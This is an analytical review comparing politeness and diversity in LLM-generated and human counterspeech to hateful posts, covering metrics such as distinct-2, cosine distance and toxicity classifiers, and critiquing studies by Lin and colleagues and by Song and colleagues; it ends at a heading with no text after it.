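# LLM and Human Counterspeech Compared: Politeness, Diversity and the Causes of Uniform Model Output

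## Counterspeech and how its tone and variety are measured

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges, condemns or rebuts a hateful or abusive message. Campaign groups and ordinary users post it on social media, and it appeals to people who want to reduce online abuse without deleting posts or banning accounts. Writing it well takes time and skill, and long exposure to abuse wears people down, so researchers have been building tools that use large language models to draft the replies. Several studies have compared model and human replies, and they tend to report that the models' replies are more polite and more alike. Both results depend heavily on who counts as a counterspeaker and on how politeness and similarity are measured.

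### What counts as counterspeech

*Vectors for Counterspeech on Twitter* (Wright, Ruths and colleagues, 2017) defines counterspeech as a direct response to hateful or harmful speech. It distinguishes this from a broader usage that includes education, propaganda and public information. Comparisons between people and models need the narrower definition because they pair each reply with a particular message.

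Researchers disagree about whether hostile replies count as counterspeech. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026), in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, define counterspeech as non-aggressive and informed, which rules out a reply that insults the original poster. Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, count any reply that challenges or condemns the hate in another comment, even if the reply is insulting.

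Whether hostile replies count as counterspeech affects how polite humans appear. In *Thou Shalt Not Hate*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018) found hostile language in 2,741 of the 6,898 counterspeech comments they labelled under hateful YouTube videos, or about 40%. Excluding those comments makes the human average much more polite. For *CROWDCOUNTER*, Saha, Datta and colleagues (2024) paid crowd workers to write replies and told them not to be hostile, which produced a benchmark close to one with the hostile comments removed. A model that seems polite compared with the YouTube commenters may therefore be no more polite than these workers.

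### The nine strategies

Lin and colleagues sort replies into nine categories by strategy. The scheme goes back to the Dangerous Speech Project's *Counterspeech on Twitter* (2016), a field study by Susan Benesch and colleagues. Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues report in *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2024) that Benesch's group identified eight categories, including one for tone and one for the use of media. Mathew and colleagues split tone in two, reasoning that a kind reply can calm a conversation and a hostile one is unlikely to. Later annotators dropped media and added the counter question. Some of the examples below come from *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, the Dangerous Speech Project's practical guide by Benesch, Ruths and colleagues. Others come from Chung and colleagues and from Mathew and colleagues.

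- **Presenting facts:** correcting a false claim.
- **Pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction:** answering a complaint that immigrants steal British resources by bringing up what the British Empire took from its colonies.
- **Warning of consequences:** reminding the poster that employers can read the post too.
- **Affiliation:** claiming common ground with the poster or the target, as in "I am also a conservative, but…"
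- **Denouncing:** calling the message hateful.
- **Counter question:** asking whether the poster objects to all immigrants or only to those from poorer countries.
- **Humour and sarcasm:** laughing at a preacher's tirade, then affecting surprise that he meant it.
- **Positive tone:** empathic, kind, polite or civil wording.
- **Hostile language:** abuse or obscenity in return.

Positive tone and hostile language describe how a reply sounds, while the other seven categories mostly describe what it does, so the categories overlap. Mathew and colleagues let annotators give a comment several labels, and the 6,898 comments received 9,119 labels in total.

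A polite strategy is also not necessarily effective. Benesch and colleagues recommend empathy and humour, but also warnings and labelling posts as racist or bigoted. They advise against insults and against using fact-checking to persuade the original poster, since people with entrenched views tend to fit new facts to the conclusion they already hold.

### How an assistant model comes to write a reply

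Developers first train a base model only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses the open model family Olmo 3, whose base model saw 6 trillion tokens in its main training run. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so after a hateful comment it might produce a rebuttal, another hateful comment or the footer of the web page.

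Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect example prompts with the responses they want and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. The Instruct version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.2 million such examples, some of them generated by OpenAI's GPT models.

In the next stage, preference optimisation, human or automated judges pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then adjust the assistant so that its responses earn higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 Instruct's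 developers used roughly 260,000 pairs, then added a round of reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check, such as whether code runs correctly. Courtesy can come from the sample responses in SFT or from judges who favour courteous answers, and counting the finished model's polite replies does not show which.

When a user asks an assistant to answer a hateful comment, the software wraps the request in a chat template, which uses role markers and special tokens to separate the user's words from the assistant's. Post-training examples normally contain the same markers, so including them pushes the output towards the assistant's usual manner.

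The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. If z is the model's raw score for a token and T is the temperature, the token's probability is proportional to exp(z / T). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the more likely token's probability rises to 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.67 at 2. Temperature only rescales the odds that training produced. If training made one token a thousand times more likely than another, it is still about 32 times more likely at a temperature of 2.

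Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's output on a few likely responses when many would be acceptable. A hostile comment about immigrants, for example, could reasonably be answered with a statistic, a joke, a question or a personal story. Giving the same answer every time to an arithmetic problem is not mode collapse, because only one answer is correct. Karouzos and colleagues use the related term "output diversity collapse" for a loss of variety relative to the base model. A model whose replies are less varied than human replies has not necessarily collapsed in this sense, because its base model might already have been less varied than people.

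### Scoring politeness

Researchers can measure politeness with a classifier, a separate model trained on sentences that people have rated for politeness. It scores new sentences consistently and at low cost, but it also reproduces patterns in its training data. A classifier that has learned to associate "please" with courtesy may rate "please stop embarrassing yourself" as polite.

Human raters are more likely to notice a sneer. They score each reply, say from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages the scores. But raters differ in what they find rude, and a reply that seems warm to one may seem condescending to another.

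A third approach counts how often replies use each strategy. By this measure, the model's replies are more polite if a larger share of them than of the human replies use a positive tone and a smaller share use hostile language. The result depends on annotators applying the labels consistently. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Mathew and colleagues reached 0.743 on a strict version of this measure, while the crowd workers employed by Lin and colleagues reached 0.352 on the choice of strategy, before in-house annotators made the final decisions. Counting strategies can also miss politeness when each reply gets only one label, because a courteous correction may be labeled as presenting facts and so not count toward the positive-tone share.

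Many papers also report toxicity. Saha and colleagues, like Lin and colleagues, run each reply through a classifier trained to separate toxic from non-toxic posts, and report its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the reply is toxic. A low score means that the reply does not resemble the hateful and offensive posts in the training data, which is not enough to make it polite. "Where is the evidence for this claim?" is curt but not toxic, and sarcasm can humiliate someone without using a rude word. The classifier is also likely to rate some gentle replies as toxic, since a reply that repeats a slur in order to object to it contains a word that marks toxic posts.

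The published averages give some reason to doubt that toxicity scores closely track hostility. The human replies in Lin and colleagues' collection, 16% of which use hostile language, have a mean toxicity of 0.13. The replies in CROWDCOUNTER, whose writers were told to avoid hostility, have a mean of 0.16. The score may partly reflect topic, which could explain the reversal, because CROWDCOUNTER's replies answer posts that attack ethnic and religious groups and probably name those groups more often.

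### Measuring variety

Lexical diversity is variety of words and phrases across a set of texts. The usual measure in counterspeech research is distinct-2:

distinct-2 = number of different word pairs / total number of word pairs

A word pair here is two adjacent words. A value of 1 means that no pair occurs twice. Some papers also report the entropy of the word pairs, which is higher when a text uses many pairs about equally often than when a few pairs dominate.

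Semantic diversity is variety of meaning. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, placing texts of similar meaning close together, and the cosine of the angle between two such lists is near 1 when the meanings are close. For K texts with embeddings e₁ to e_K, the mean pairwise cosine distance is:

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × (sum of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs i < j)

A value near 0 means that the texts all say much the same thing.

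The Vendi score uses the same table of similarities to express variety as the number of completely different texts that would be equally varied. It is calculated from the entropy of the table's eigenvalues, which show how many independent directions the texts spread over. For K texts, the score ranges from 1, when all are identical, to K, when none resembles another.

Two small sets of invented replies show how far lexical and semantic measures can part company. The first contains three polite paraphrases:

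- Everyone deserves respect, whatever their faith.
- Each person deserves respect, no matter what they believe.
- Let's treat people kindly regardless of religion.

They contain 19 word pairs, and only "deserves respect" occurs twice, so distinct-2 is 18/19, or 0.95. The replies in the other set do different things but open with the same words:

- Do you have any evidence for that?
- Do you have any idea how silly that sounds?
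- Do you have any Muslim neighbours?

There are again 19 word pairs, but "do you", "you have" and "have any" each occur three times, so there are only 13 different pairs and distinct-2 is 13/19, or 0.68. For the semantic measures, suppose an embedding model gave every pair of paraphrases a cosine similarity of 0.8 and every pair of questions 0.3.

| Set of replies | Distinct-2 | Mean cosine distance | Vendi score (out of 3) |
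|---|---|---|---|
| Polite paraphrases | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| Varied questions | 0.68 | 0.70 | 2.8 |

The paraphrases score higher than the other set for variety on Distinct-2 but much lower on the semantic measures. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar mismatch in practice, in models whose vocabulary widened during post-training while their outputs converged in meaning.

Distinct-2 also tends to fall as texts get longer, whoever writes them, because common pairs such as "of the" recur and the total number of pairs grows faster than the number of different ones. If a writer draws at random from 1,000 equally likely word pairs, a text of 100 pairs will contain about 95 different ones, for a score of 0.95. A text of 1,000 pairs will contain about 632 different ones, and the score drops to 0.63 although the writer's habits have not changed. This lowers models' scores relative to people's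 whenever the models' replies are longer, as they were in Lin and colleagues' study, where GPT-4 averaged 46 words and the human repliers 19. Entropy over word pairs has the opposite bias, because a longer text has room for more different pairs. Karouzos and colleagues correct for length by dividing the number of different word sequences by the number that random drawing would produce in a text of that length.

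Entropy can also describe the mix of strategies. If pₖ is the share of replies that use strategy k, then:

H = −(sum of pₖ × log₂ pₖ)

H is 0 when every reply uses the same strategy and reaches its maximum when all strategies are equally common. With nine strategies and an "other" category, the maximum is 3.32 bits. The formula gives 3.03 bits for the human replies and 3.12 for GPT-4's, using the shares that Lin and colleagues publish. Without the "other" category, which is much larger for GPT-4, the figures are 2.99 and 2.96. By this measure, GPT-4 spread its replies over the strategies about as evenly as people did, so any sameness must lie in how it carried out the strategies.

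Novelty measures how far a text lies from a reference set of existing texts. It is separate from diversity, since a hundred copies of a sentence nobody has written before are novel but not diverse. A novelty score means little unless the reader knows what the reference set contains. For a model fine-tuned on counterspeech, the natural reference set is the replies it trained on, but a model that is only prompted has no obvious one. Lin and colleagues only prompted their models and do not state what they compared the replies with, so their novelty score is hard to interpret.

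### Variety for one comment and variety across many

All these formulas apply to a set of texts, and researchers build the set in two ways. Per-input diversity is variety among many outputs for the same prompt. Across-input diversity is variety among outputs for different prompts, with one output for each. Karouzos and colleagues measure per-input diversity by drawing 16 responses to each prompt, computing the diversity of those 16, and averaging over prompts. Saha and colleagues compare all the replies in the collection with one another, and Lin and colleagues, who follow their method, generate replies to many different comments. Most counterspeech studies measure across-input diversity, while most research on mode collapse measures per-input diversity.

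The two can come apart. A model might produce exactly one reply to any given comment, the same every time, yet tailor it closely to what the comment said. Its per-input diversity would be zero and its across-input diversity high. For mean cosine distance the relation is exact, provided that the replies are independent draws:

across-input distance = per-input distance + spread of the average replies

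The last term measures how much the average embedding of the model's possible replies varies from one comment to the next. A model can therefore get a low across-input score because its replies to any one comment vary little, or because it replies to different comments in much the same way. Only the first is mode collapse in the per-input sense. A model that posts a stock appeal for mutual respect under every comment is mainly failing to tailor its replies, and more random sampling would do little to fix that.

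Across-input scores also depend on who wrote the human replies, so human variety is not a fixed standard. The 853 replies in Lin and colleagues' collection come from Twitter users at large and have a semantic diversity of 0.90. In Saha and colleagues' comparison, two older collections of crowd-written replies to posts from Gab and Reddit score 0.73 and 0.72. CROWDCOUNTER scores 0.85, partly because its design assigned each worker a type of reply and sent back any text too similar to a common reply. Comparing one model with a crowd is also a demanding test, since a single person answering 853 hostile comments would surely start to repeat themselves.

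Per-input diversity in human replies cannot be measured from a dataset with only one human reply per comment. CROWDCOUNTER would allow at least a rough estimate, because it has about 2.6 replies per hateful post. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF reduced both kinds of diversity, so a common cause is plausible. To show a common cause for counterspeech, a study would have to generate several replies to each comment from both a base model and its post-trained version, then measure both kinds of diversity in each model's replies.

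## Replies to hostile news comments: the study that states the claim most directly

In an August 2025 paper, Lin and colleagues claim that models' replies are more polite than people's, but less novel and less diverse. The people and models in their study answered the same comments, so differences in topic cannot explain differences in the replies. The politeness result holds up well. The models' replies are also less diverse, but the gap is less than half the size the paper reports. The claim about novelty is not backed by a figure for human replies.

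### The comments and the replies

The collection contains 853 pairs of an offensive Twitter comment on a news article and another user's reply. The 279 articles come from BAT, an earlier dataset that links Twitter reactions to news stories rated by people for political bias. Lin and colleagues hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and accepted only workers with its "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a strong record.

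Over 70% of the offensive comments supported the article, and 12% were unrelated to it. The share of comments opposing the article was nearly twice as high under unreliable articles as under reliable ones, based on ratings from the company Ad Fontes Media. The annotators classed 95.7% of the replies as counterspeech, using a definition that allows insults. They agreed much less on which strategy a reply used, with a kappa of 0.352.

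### The models and the prompts

The models were GPT-3.5 (in its March 2023 version), GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, all from OpenAI, and Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta with downloadable weights. They date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are for an older generation of assistants. All four had gone through post-training, and the study included no base model for comparison, so it cannot show whether post-training caused the sameness it found.

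Each model wrote replies using three kinds of prompt. The plain prompt contained only the comment and a request for counterspeech. The strategy prompt named one of the nine strategies and, in the main results, added five human replies as examples. The headline prompt included the title of the news article.

The strategy and headline prompts open by describing counterspeech as a response "aiming to foster understanding or discourage harmful behavior", and they address the model as a helpful assistant. The Twitter users were given no such instructions. Lin and colleagues describe the plain prompt without printing it, but even the word "counterspeech" probably makes a model more civil, since guides to counterspeech often advise against insults. Some of the difference in tone may therefore come from the prompts. Asking the models just to reply as a Twitter user would have been closer to what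 the people were doing.

### Tone

Crowd workers also labelled the replies that GPT-4 wrote to the plain prompt. The paper does not state whether in-house annotators settled disagreements over these labels, as they did for the human replies.

| Strategy | Human replies (%) | GPT-4 replies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 12.9 | 20.2 |
| Hostile language | 16.0 | 6.9 |
| Humour and sarcasm | 16.8 | 8.6 |
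| Counter question | 8.87 | 3.28 |
| Pointing out hypocrisy | 18.1 | 16.1 |
| Denouncing | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| Presenting facts | 10.0 | 13.7 |
| Warning of consequences | 3.46 | 7.92 |
| Affiliation | 3.04 | 3.05 |
| Others | 0.76 | 7.70 |

GPT-4 used a positive tone more than 1.5 times as often as people did, and hostile language less than half as often. It joked about half as often and asked just over a third as many counter-questions. But it was not gentler in every way, as it also issued more than twice as many warnings.

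These shares describe only GPT-4, but the toxicity scores cover all four models and show the same pattern. The human replies average 0.13, while the models' plain replies average between 0.039 and 0.057, which is 56% to 70% lower.

The labels probably understate the difference in tone between the human and GPT-4 replies. About one in fourteen of GPT-4's replies to a plain request were labelled hostile, which is odd, and the plain-request replies printed in the paper are all gentle, including one that begins "I understand you're upset". Agreement on the human replies was low, so some of the "hostile" labels are likely to be mistakes, and random mistakes make two sets of replies look more alike than they are.

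Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*, found even fewer jokes and questions in replies from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They used an automatic classifier to sort its replies to posts from four collections, and it found practically none of either. When they told ChatGPT to start with an opening typical of a joke or a question, the share still did not pass 2%. This result is doubtful because a reply that opens with "Why do you think" is normally a question. The classifier was trained on human comments and may have failed to recognise ChatGPT's questions. The human labels in the table are noisy, but they are better evidence on this point.

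### The size of the diversity gap

The human replies score 0.90 for semantic diversity, and every model scores lower under every prompt.

| Model | Plain prompt | Strategy and five examples | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.658 | 0.791 | 0.665 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.578 | 0.756 | 0.608 |
| GPT-4 | 0.624 | 0.779 | 0.678 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.632 | 0.605 | 0.635 |
| Average | 0.623 | 0.733 | 0.647 |

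The paper states that the models' replies lack diversity by 69%. Its own table does not support a loss of that size. GPT-4's plain-prompt score of 0.624 is 69% *of* the human score, and so is the four-model average. Lin and colleagues seem to have reported the part that remained as the part that was missing. The shortfall for GPT-4 is:

(0.90 − 0.624) / 0.90 = 0.31, or about 31%

For the other models, the figure ranges from 27% (GPT-3.5) to 36% (GPT-4o mini). The gap is still large and appears in models from two developers.

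In the main tables, only the semantic measure of diversity has figures for both the models and the people. The tables give distinct-2 and word-pair entropy only for the models, so they cannot show whether the models' vocabulary was more repetitive than the humans'.

The tables give no human score for novelty either, so the results do not test the claim that models' replies lack it. The models score between 0.877 and 0.893 with the plain prompt. A meaningful human score would require a second set of human replies, kept apart from the reference set used to measure novelty. *CounterGeDi* (2022), a paper on steering the tone of generated counterspeech, uses the training corpus as the reference set and scores each reply by its distance from the closest sentence there. In this line of research that corpus usually consists of human replies, which would score 0 against themselves.

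Length also complicates the comparison, because GPT-4's replies average 46.1 words and the human ones 19.4. A 46-word reply has room for a courteous opening and a closing appeal for respect, whatever it says about the comment, and these stock parts make the embeddings of different replies more alike. Readers would notice the repetition too, so it is more than a measurement flaw. Still, GPT-4 might have looked less uniform if it had been limited to 19 words, but the study did not test this. Brevity alone does not guarantee a high diversity score, since the crowd-written replies to Gab and Reddit posts are even shorter, at about 16 words, and less varied than the Twitter replies.

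### Where the sameness lies

GPT-4 spread its replies over the strategies about as evenly as people did, so the sameness probably lies in how it carried them out. The entropy of the strategy shares is 2.10 nats for people and 2.16 nats for GPT-4, equivalent to using 8.2 and 8.7 strategies equally often. But about a quarter of GPT-4's replies would have to move to a different strategy to reproduce the human mix.

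A shift of that size could reduce variety if it favoured strategies whose replies tend to sound alike, and there is some sign that it did. Lin and colleagues also measured diversity within each strategy by giving the models the headline and telling them which strategy to use. GPT-4's diversity scores were 0.68 within positive tone and 0.69 within denouncing, both of which it used more than people did, and 0.85 within humour and sarcasm, which it used less.

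The effect is small, however. GPT-4's nine within-strategy scores average 0.756 when weighted by its own mix of strategies and 0.770 when weighted by the human mix. The difference of 0.014 is about a twentieth of the 0.276 gap between GPT-4 and people. This calculation is rough because it leaves out the distance between replies that use different strategies, but it suggests that GPT-4 would still have been much less varied than people even with a human mix of jokes, questions and insults.

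Lin and colleagues describe the plain-prompt replies as "almost the same" and give two examples. The first is a request to keep the conversation "respectful and productive". The second contains the phrase "everyone deserves respect and understanding" and a call for a culture of equality. Apart from a mention of gender in the second, nothing in either reply shows what the poster had written.

These examples also cast some doubt on the entropy figures. Both would fit under positive tone, but only a fifth of GPT-4's labels are positive tone. Annotators who guess tend to spread their labels over the categories, so pure guesswork would give even identical replies a high entropy. If GPT-4's labels were checked less than the human ones, GPT-4's real mix of strategies may be narrower than it appears.

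In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) had GPT-4o mini write 324 replies to hateful claims that also contained misinformation. Then 23 professional fact-checkers and staff of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) revised the replies. The model repeatedly used phrases such as "it's important to recognize". In the replies that followed NGO guidelines, the editors removed "important" and "recognize" more often than any other words. Editing lowered the repetition score in three of the four groups of replies and raised it slightly in the smallest group, which had 32 replies.

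The paper is from May 2026, but its model is one of the four that Lin and colleagues used, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones. The editors started from the model's drafts, so their versions are not an independent sample of human writing. The study confirms that the model's drafts contain the stock phrases and that professionals cut many of them, but it doesn't measure how far the model falls short of people writing from scratch.

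### What examples of human replies change

Naming a strategy and adding five randomly chosen examples raised average semantic diversity by 17.6%, from 0.623 to 0.733. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 each narrowed their gap with people by about 55%, while Llama 3's score fell slightly.

Nearly all of the gain came from the examples. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which scored 0.658 with the plain prompt and 0.672 when the prompt named a strategy but gave no examples. It scored 0.782 with three examples, 0.791 with five and 0.778 with ten. Lin and colleagues call five the optimal number, but they give no margins of error, and the differences between three, five and ten are small. The negligible effect of naming a strategy fits the entropy result. Prescribing strategies should not help much if a model already spreads its replies over them, whereas an example shows the model another way to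 carry one out.

Llama 3 seems to have picked up little of the examples' wording. GLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the human reply to the same comment. With the examples, it nearly doubled for each of the GPT models, though from a very low level, and stayed at 0.004 for Llama 3. Llama 3 also had the lowest distinct-2 and the highest word-pair entropy of the four with either prompt. Lin and colleagues attribute the high entropy to unpredictable phrasing. Long replies would also produce low distinct-2 and high entropy, but the paper gives no average length for Llama 3.

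Length may also have inflated the GPT models' lexical scores. With examples, GPT-4's distinct-2 rose from 0.521 to 0.673 while its word-pair entropy fell from 10.8 to 8.5. Both changes would be expected if the model had copied the brevity of the examples. The rise in semantic diversity is better evidence of real variety, although shorter replies also leave less room for stock phrases.

The examples had a cost, at least according to the automatic scores. Toxicity rose for every model, and a score for "counterspeech quality" fell.

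| Model | Toxicity, plain | Toxicity, examples | Counterspeech quality, plain | Counterspeech quality, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.057 | 0.081 | 0.869 | 0.531 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| GPT-4 | 0.039 | 0.058 | 0.793 | 0.605 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.773 | 0.584 |

The rise in toxicity is modest. Even GPT-3.5, the most toxic of the four, stayed well below the human average of 0.13.

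The drop in counterspeech quality is much larger, but part of it comes from how quality is scored. The score is a classifier's confidence that a text is counterspeech. Saha, Agrawal and colleagues trained the classifier with hostile counterspeech among the negative examples, so a model that imitates an insulting human reply scores lower, even though Lin and colleagues count that reply as counterspeech. The classifier is also not especially accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.70.

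The classifier also gives human replies low scores. Saha, Agrawal and colleagues report an average of 0.90 for ChatGPT's replies to Gab posts. In the CROWDCOUNTER paper, Saha and colleagues used the same classifier on crowd workers' replies to Gab posts and got 0.48. The CROWDCOUNTER replies, whose writers were told not to be hostile, reached only 0.51. So the classifier seems to favor prose that sounds like an assistant's. Lin and colleagues do not report a score for their own human replies. If those would also score about 0.5, the examples moved the models' scores towards the human level, as imitation should.

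The score still has some value. Saha and colleagues asked four experts to rate generated replies from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated with the classifier's scores at between 0.52 and 0.77, depending on the strategy. They chose the best- and worst-scoring replies, which tends to inflate a correlation, but some of the drop in score may still be a real loss of quality. Human ratings of the replies written with examples would help to settle this, but Lin and colleagues report none.

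The strategies that produced more varied replies did not always produce more toxic ones. The GPT models' replies were most varied when they used humour and sarcasm, with diversity of about 0.85, and this strategy also produced GPT-3.5's most toxic replies, at 0.157. Replies that presented facts were nearly as varied, with diversity between 0.81 and 0.83, but their toxicity was between 0.04 and 0.07. Someone who wants varied replies with low toxicity could start by asking for facts, if a person checks them, because the study did not measure accuracy.

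The models also differed in how toxic their replies were when they were told to use hostile language. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached toxicity scores of 0.127 and 0.123, close to the average for all the human replies, while GPT-4o mini stayed at 0.058. Politeness in the two older models looks like a default that a prompt can change, whereas GPT-4o mini departed less from it.

### Adding the headline

Most of the offensive comments expressed a position on the article above them, so a model given only the comment may lack the context to identify what the argument is about. Adding the headline should help the model tailor its replies, which should then differ more between articles.

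Average semantic diversity rose only slightly, from 0.623 to 0.647 (about 4%). GPT-4 gained the most, closing a fifth of its gap with people, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 hardly changed. Distinct-2 fell for all four models, so the replies varied a little more in meaning but repeated more word pairs, possibly because they got longer.

Lin and colleagues describe their main results more positively than these numbers warrant. They report that novelty rose and that the quality scores improved significantly, though they give no significance test. The counter-argument quality score did rise for the three GPT models, and toxicity stayed low, but GPT-4's novelty and counterspeech quality both fell.

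The replies that the paper prints as successes are not very specific either. A commenter on an article about Jimmy Carter's modest house accused the Biden family of taking millions from China and Ukraine. The model, which was given both the headline and examples, answered with "I appreciate your passion for politics", a reminder that everyone is American and a call for common ground. The reply mentions neither the accusation nor Carter. Another reply, to a comment about people who refuse to believe in Covid, names the disease but would fit almost any argument about the pandemic.

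A headline may give a model too little to work with. Martone and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini whole documents, and how much it repeated itself depended heavily on which ones. Its replies had a repetition score of 3.0 when they drew on fact-checking articles, a different one for each claim, and 7.3 when they drew on NGO material about common myths, where the same passages recurred from claim to claim. Martone and colleagues attribute the difference to the recurring source text, but the guidelines also differed. The model was instructed to be kind and empathetic in the NGO version, and unemotional and precise in the fact-checkers' version. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the source text from that of the guidelines, so asking for warmth may also have made the replies more repetitive.

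*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) notes that most systems still write replies mainly from the toxic message, and compares the effects of adding user profiles, the state of the conversation and community norms. It focuses mainly on how good the replies seem to readers. Replies can suit their readers better and still sound alike, so gains in persuasiveness would not show that the replies are more varied.

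### The persuasion test

Lin and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare GPT-4's replies with the human ones. Each worker saw an offensive comment with both replies, imagined having posted the comment, and chose the more convincing reply. 77.4% of them chose GPT-4's. The paper gives no sample size or margin of error with that figure.

The workers had not written the comments and may not have shared the views in them. A person who finds a comment offensive can easily prefer a courteous reply that the comment's author might see as a lecture. GPT-4's replies were also more than twice as long as the human ones, which gave it more room to make a case and may partly explain the preference. Many of the human replies were probably not meant to convince the poster, since about a third of them used hostile language or humour and sarcasm, which are often aimed at other readers.

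The test does not address how similar the model's replies are to each other, because a worker who sees one model reply next to one human reply cannot notice that the model says much the same thing in reply to other comments. Lin and colleagues warn that the lack of diversity will limit the use of such replies in practice. That is plausible, but testing it would require showing the same readers many replies from one model.

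## Replies on Reddit and in other collections: does the result repeat?

The result repeats only in part. On Reddit, a model's replies were slightly more polite on average than human ones and often used stock phrases, but the researchers did not measure diversity. In a Persian collection, three people following guidelines on respectful replies got better ratings for tone than any of four models, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher than they did on one measure of vocabulary. The comparison depends a lot on whether the human replies come from ordinary users, paid crowd workers or people trained in counterspeech.

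### The Reddit study

*Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, 2024) compared 29,181 human replies with 54,136 from a model. About half of the human replies came from users of 42 Reddit forums. The researchers kept a user's reply only if three classifiers, each trained on a different collection, all labelled it counterspeech. This filter probably favours replies that resemble textbook counterspeech and removes some jokes and insults, which would make Reddit users look more polite than they are. Crowd workers wrote the other half, in a collection that Qian and colleagues published in 2019. Lin and colleagues' two crowd-written reference sets, Gab and Reddit, come from the same collection.

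The model was Llama 2 7B Chat, a small assistant that Meta released in 2023. Song and colleagues used it in four ways:

- **Prompt:** the model wrote a reply on request.
- **Prompt and select:** the model wrote ten replies to each post, and software picked a relevant one that differed from the rest.
- **Fine-tune:** the researchers first trained the model further on human counterspeech.
- **Constrained:** they also trained it to write replies that tend to keep a conversation civil, following *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024).

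The prompt asked for a response "in Reddit Style", which is closer to what the users were doing than Lin and colleagues' request to a helpful assistant, but the prompt still used the word "counterspeech". The software also drew each token from only the eight most likely, at a temperature of 0.7, and both settings reduce variety.

### A small average gap in politeness

A classifier scored every reply for politeness from 0 to 7. Human replies averaged 2.14 and model replies 2.37, a difference of 0.23 points, or about 3% of the scale. The difference is statistically significant, but with more than 80,000 replies almost any difference would be.

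The gap comes mostly from a minority of very polite replies. In both groups, about 25% of replies scored 0 and 35% scored 1, but 20% of the model's replies scored 6, compared with 12% of the human ones. Moving 8% of replies from a score of 3 to a score of 6 would raise the mean by 0.24, enough to account for the whole difference.

The classifier may understate the politeness gap. It gave about 60% of the model's replies one of the two lowest scores, which is hard to believe because the replies quoted in the paper are full of apologies and encouragement. Two PhD students who rated 100 replies from each source also found the model's replies more polite, and Reddit users' replies the least polite. The paper shows their ratings only as a plot, so the size of the gap they found is uncertain.

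The students' ratings have a different weakness. Their guidelines gave an example for each score, and the examples for the highest scores read like chatbot output. The example for a 7 ends "Is there something else I can help you with?" The example for a 5 recommends "inclusivity, empathy, and understanding", which nearly matches a phrase that Song and colleagues criticise elsewhere as a template. Raters who learned the scale from these examples would tend to score an assistant's usual manner as polite.

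Politeness also differed between the four methods, which the pooled averages don't show. The students found the constrained replies the most polite, which makes sense because the researchers had trained that model to keep conversations civil. The paper ranks the fine-tuned model's replies as more polite than the prompted ones, but *Assessing AI-Generated Counter-Speech in Human Likeness*, a poster on the same project by Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues, calls them the most human-like "but less polite". Both describe a wide spread, from very polite to impolite, and neither gives the averages that would settle the order. The paper's word counts fit the poster better, because the fine-tuned replies contained fewer positive words than human replies, while those from the other three methods contained more. Positive words are only a rough sign of politeness, so the ranking remains uncertain.

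### Telling model replies from human ones

Song and colleagues then tested how well a classifier and the two students could tell the model's replies from human ones. Random guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5.

| Source | Replies | Classifier F1 | Human judges' F1 | Specificity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 14,799 | 0.99 | 0.96 | around 3 |
| Prompt and select | 19,436 | 0.99 | 0.96 | around 3 |
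| Constrained | 5,686 | 1.00 | 0.94 | median 1.5 |
| Fine-tune | 14,215 | 0.86 | 0.55 | mostly 3 to 4 |
| Reddit users | 14,973 | – | – | 1 to 5, often 4 or 5 |
| Crowd workers | 14,208 | – | – | median 2.5 |

The judges did little better than chance on the fine-tuned replies, but they agreed with each other on 94% of the labels, so they were evidently not guessing. They seem to have shared an idea of how a model writes that the fine-tuned replies didn't match. In that comparison, they also labelled about half of the human replies as machine-written. Song and colleagues attribute some of the judges' mistakes to human replies that sound formulaic, such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable."

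High detection scores do not show that the model's replies resemble one another. A classifier can score well using any feature that separates the model's replies from human ones. Length might be enough, since the prompted replies tended to be long, and a classifier that relied on length would detect varied long replies as easily as repetitive ones.

The fine-tuned model's success also depended on whose replies it was trained on. The classifier's F1 was 0.87 when the training replies came from the Reddit part of the crowd-written collection, and 0.97 when they came from CONAN, a collection written by experts. In this study, "human-like" means similar to the particular human replies used in the test. Those included the crowd-written collection, so the first model had been trained on one of the styles it needed to match.

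### Specificity and stock phrases

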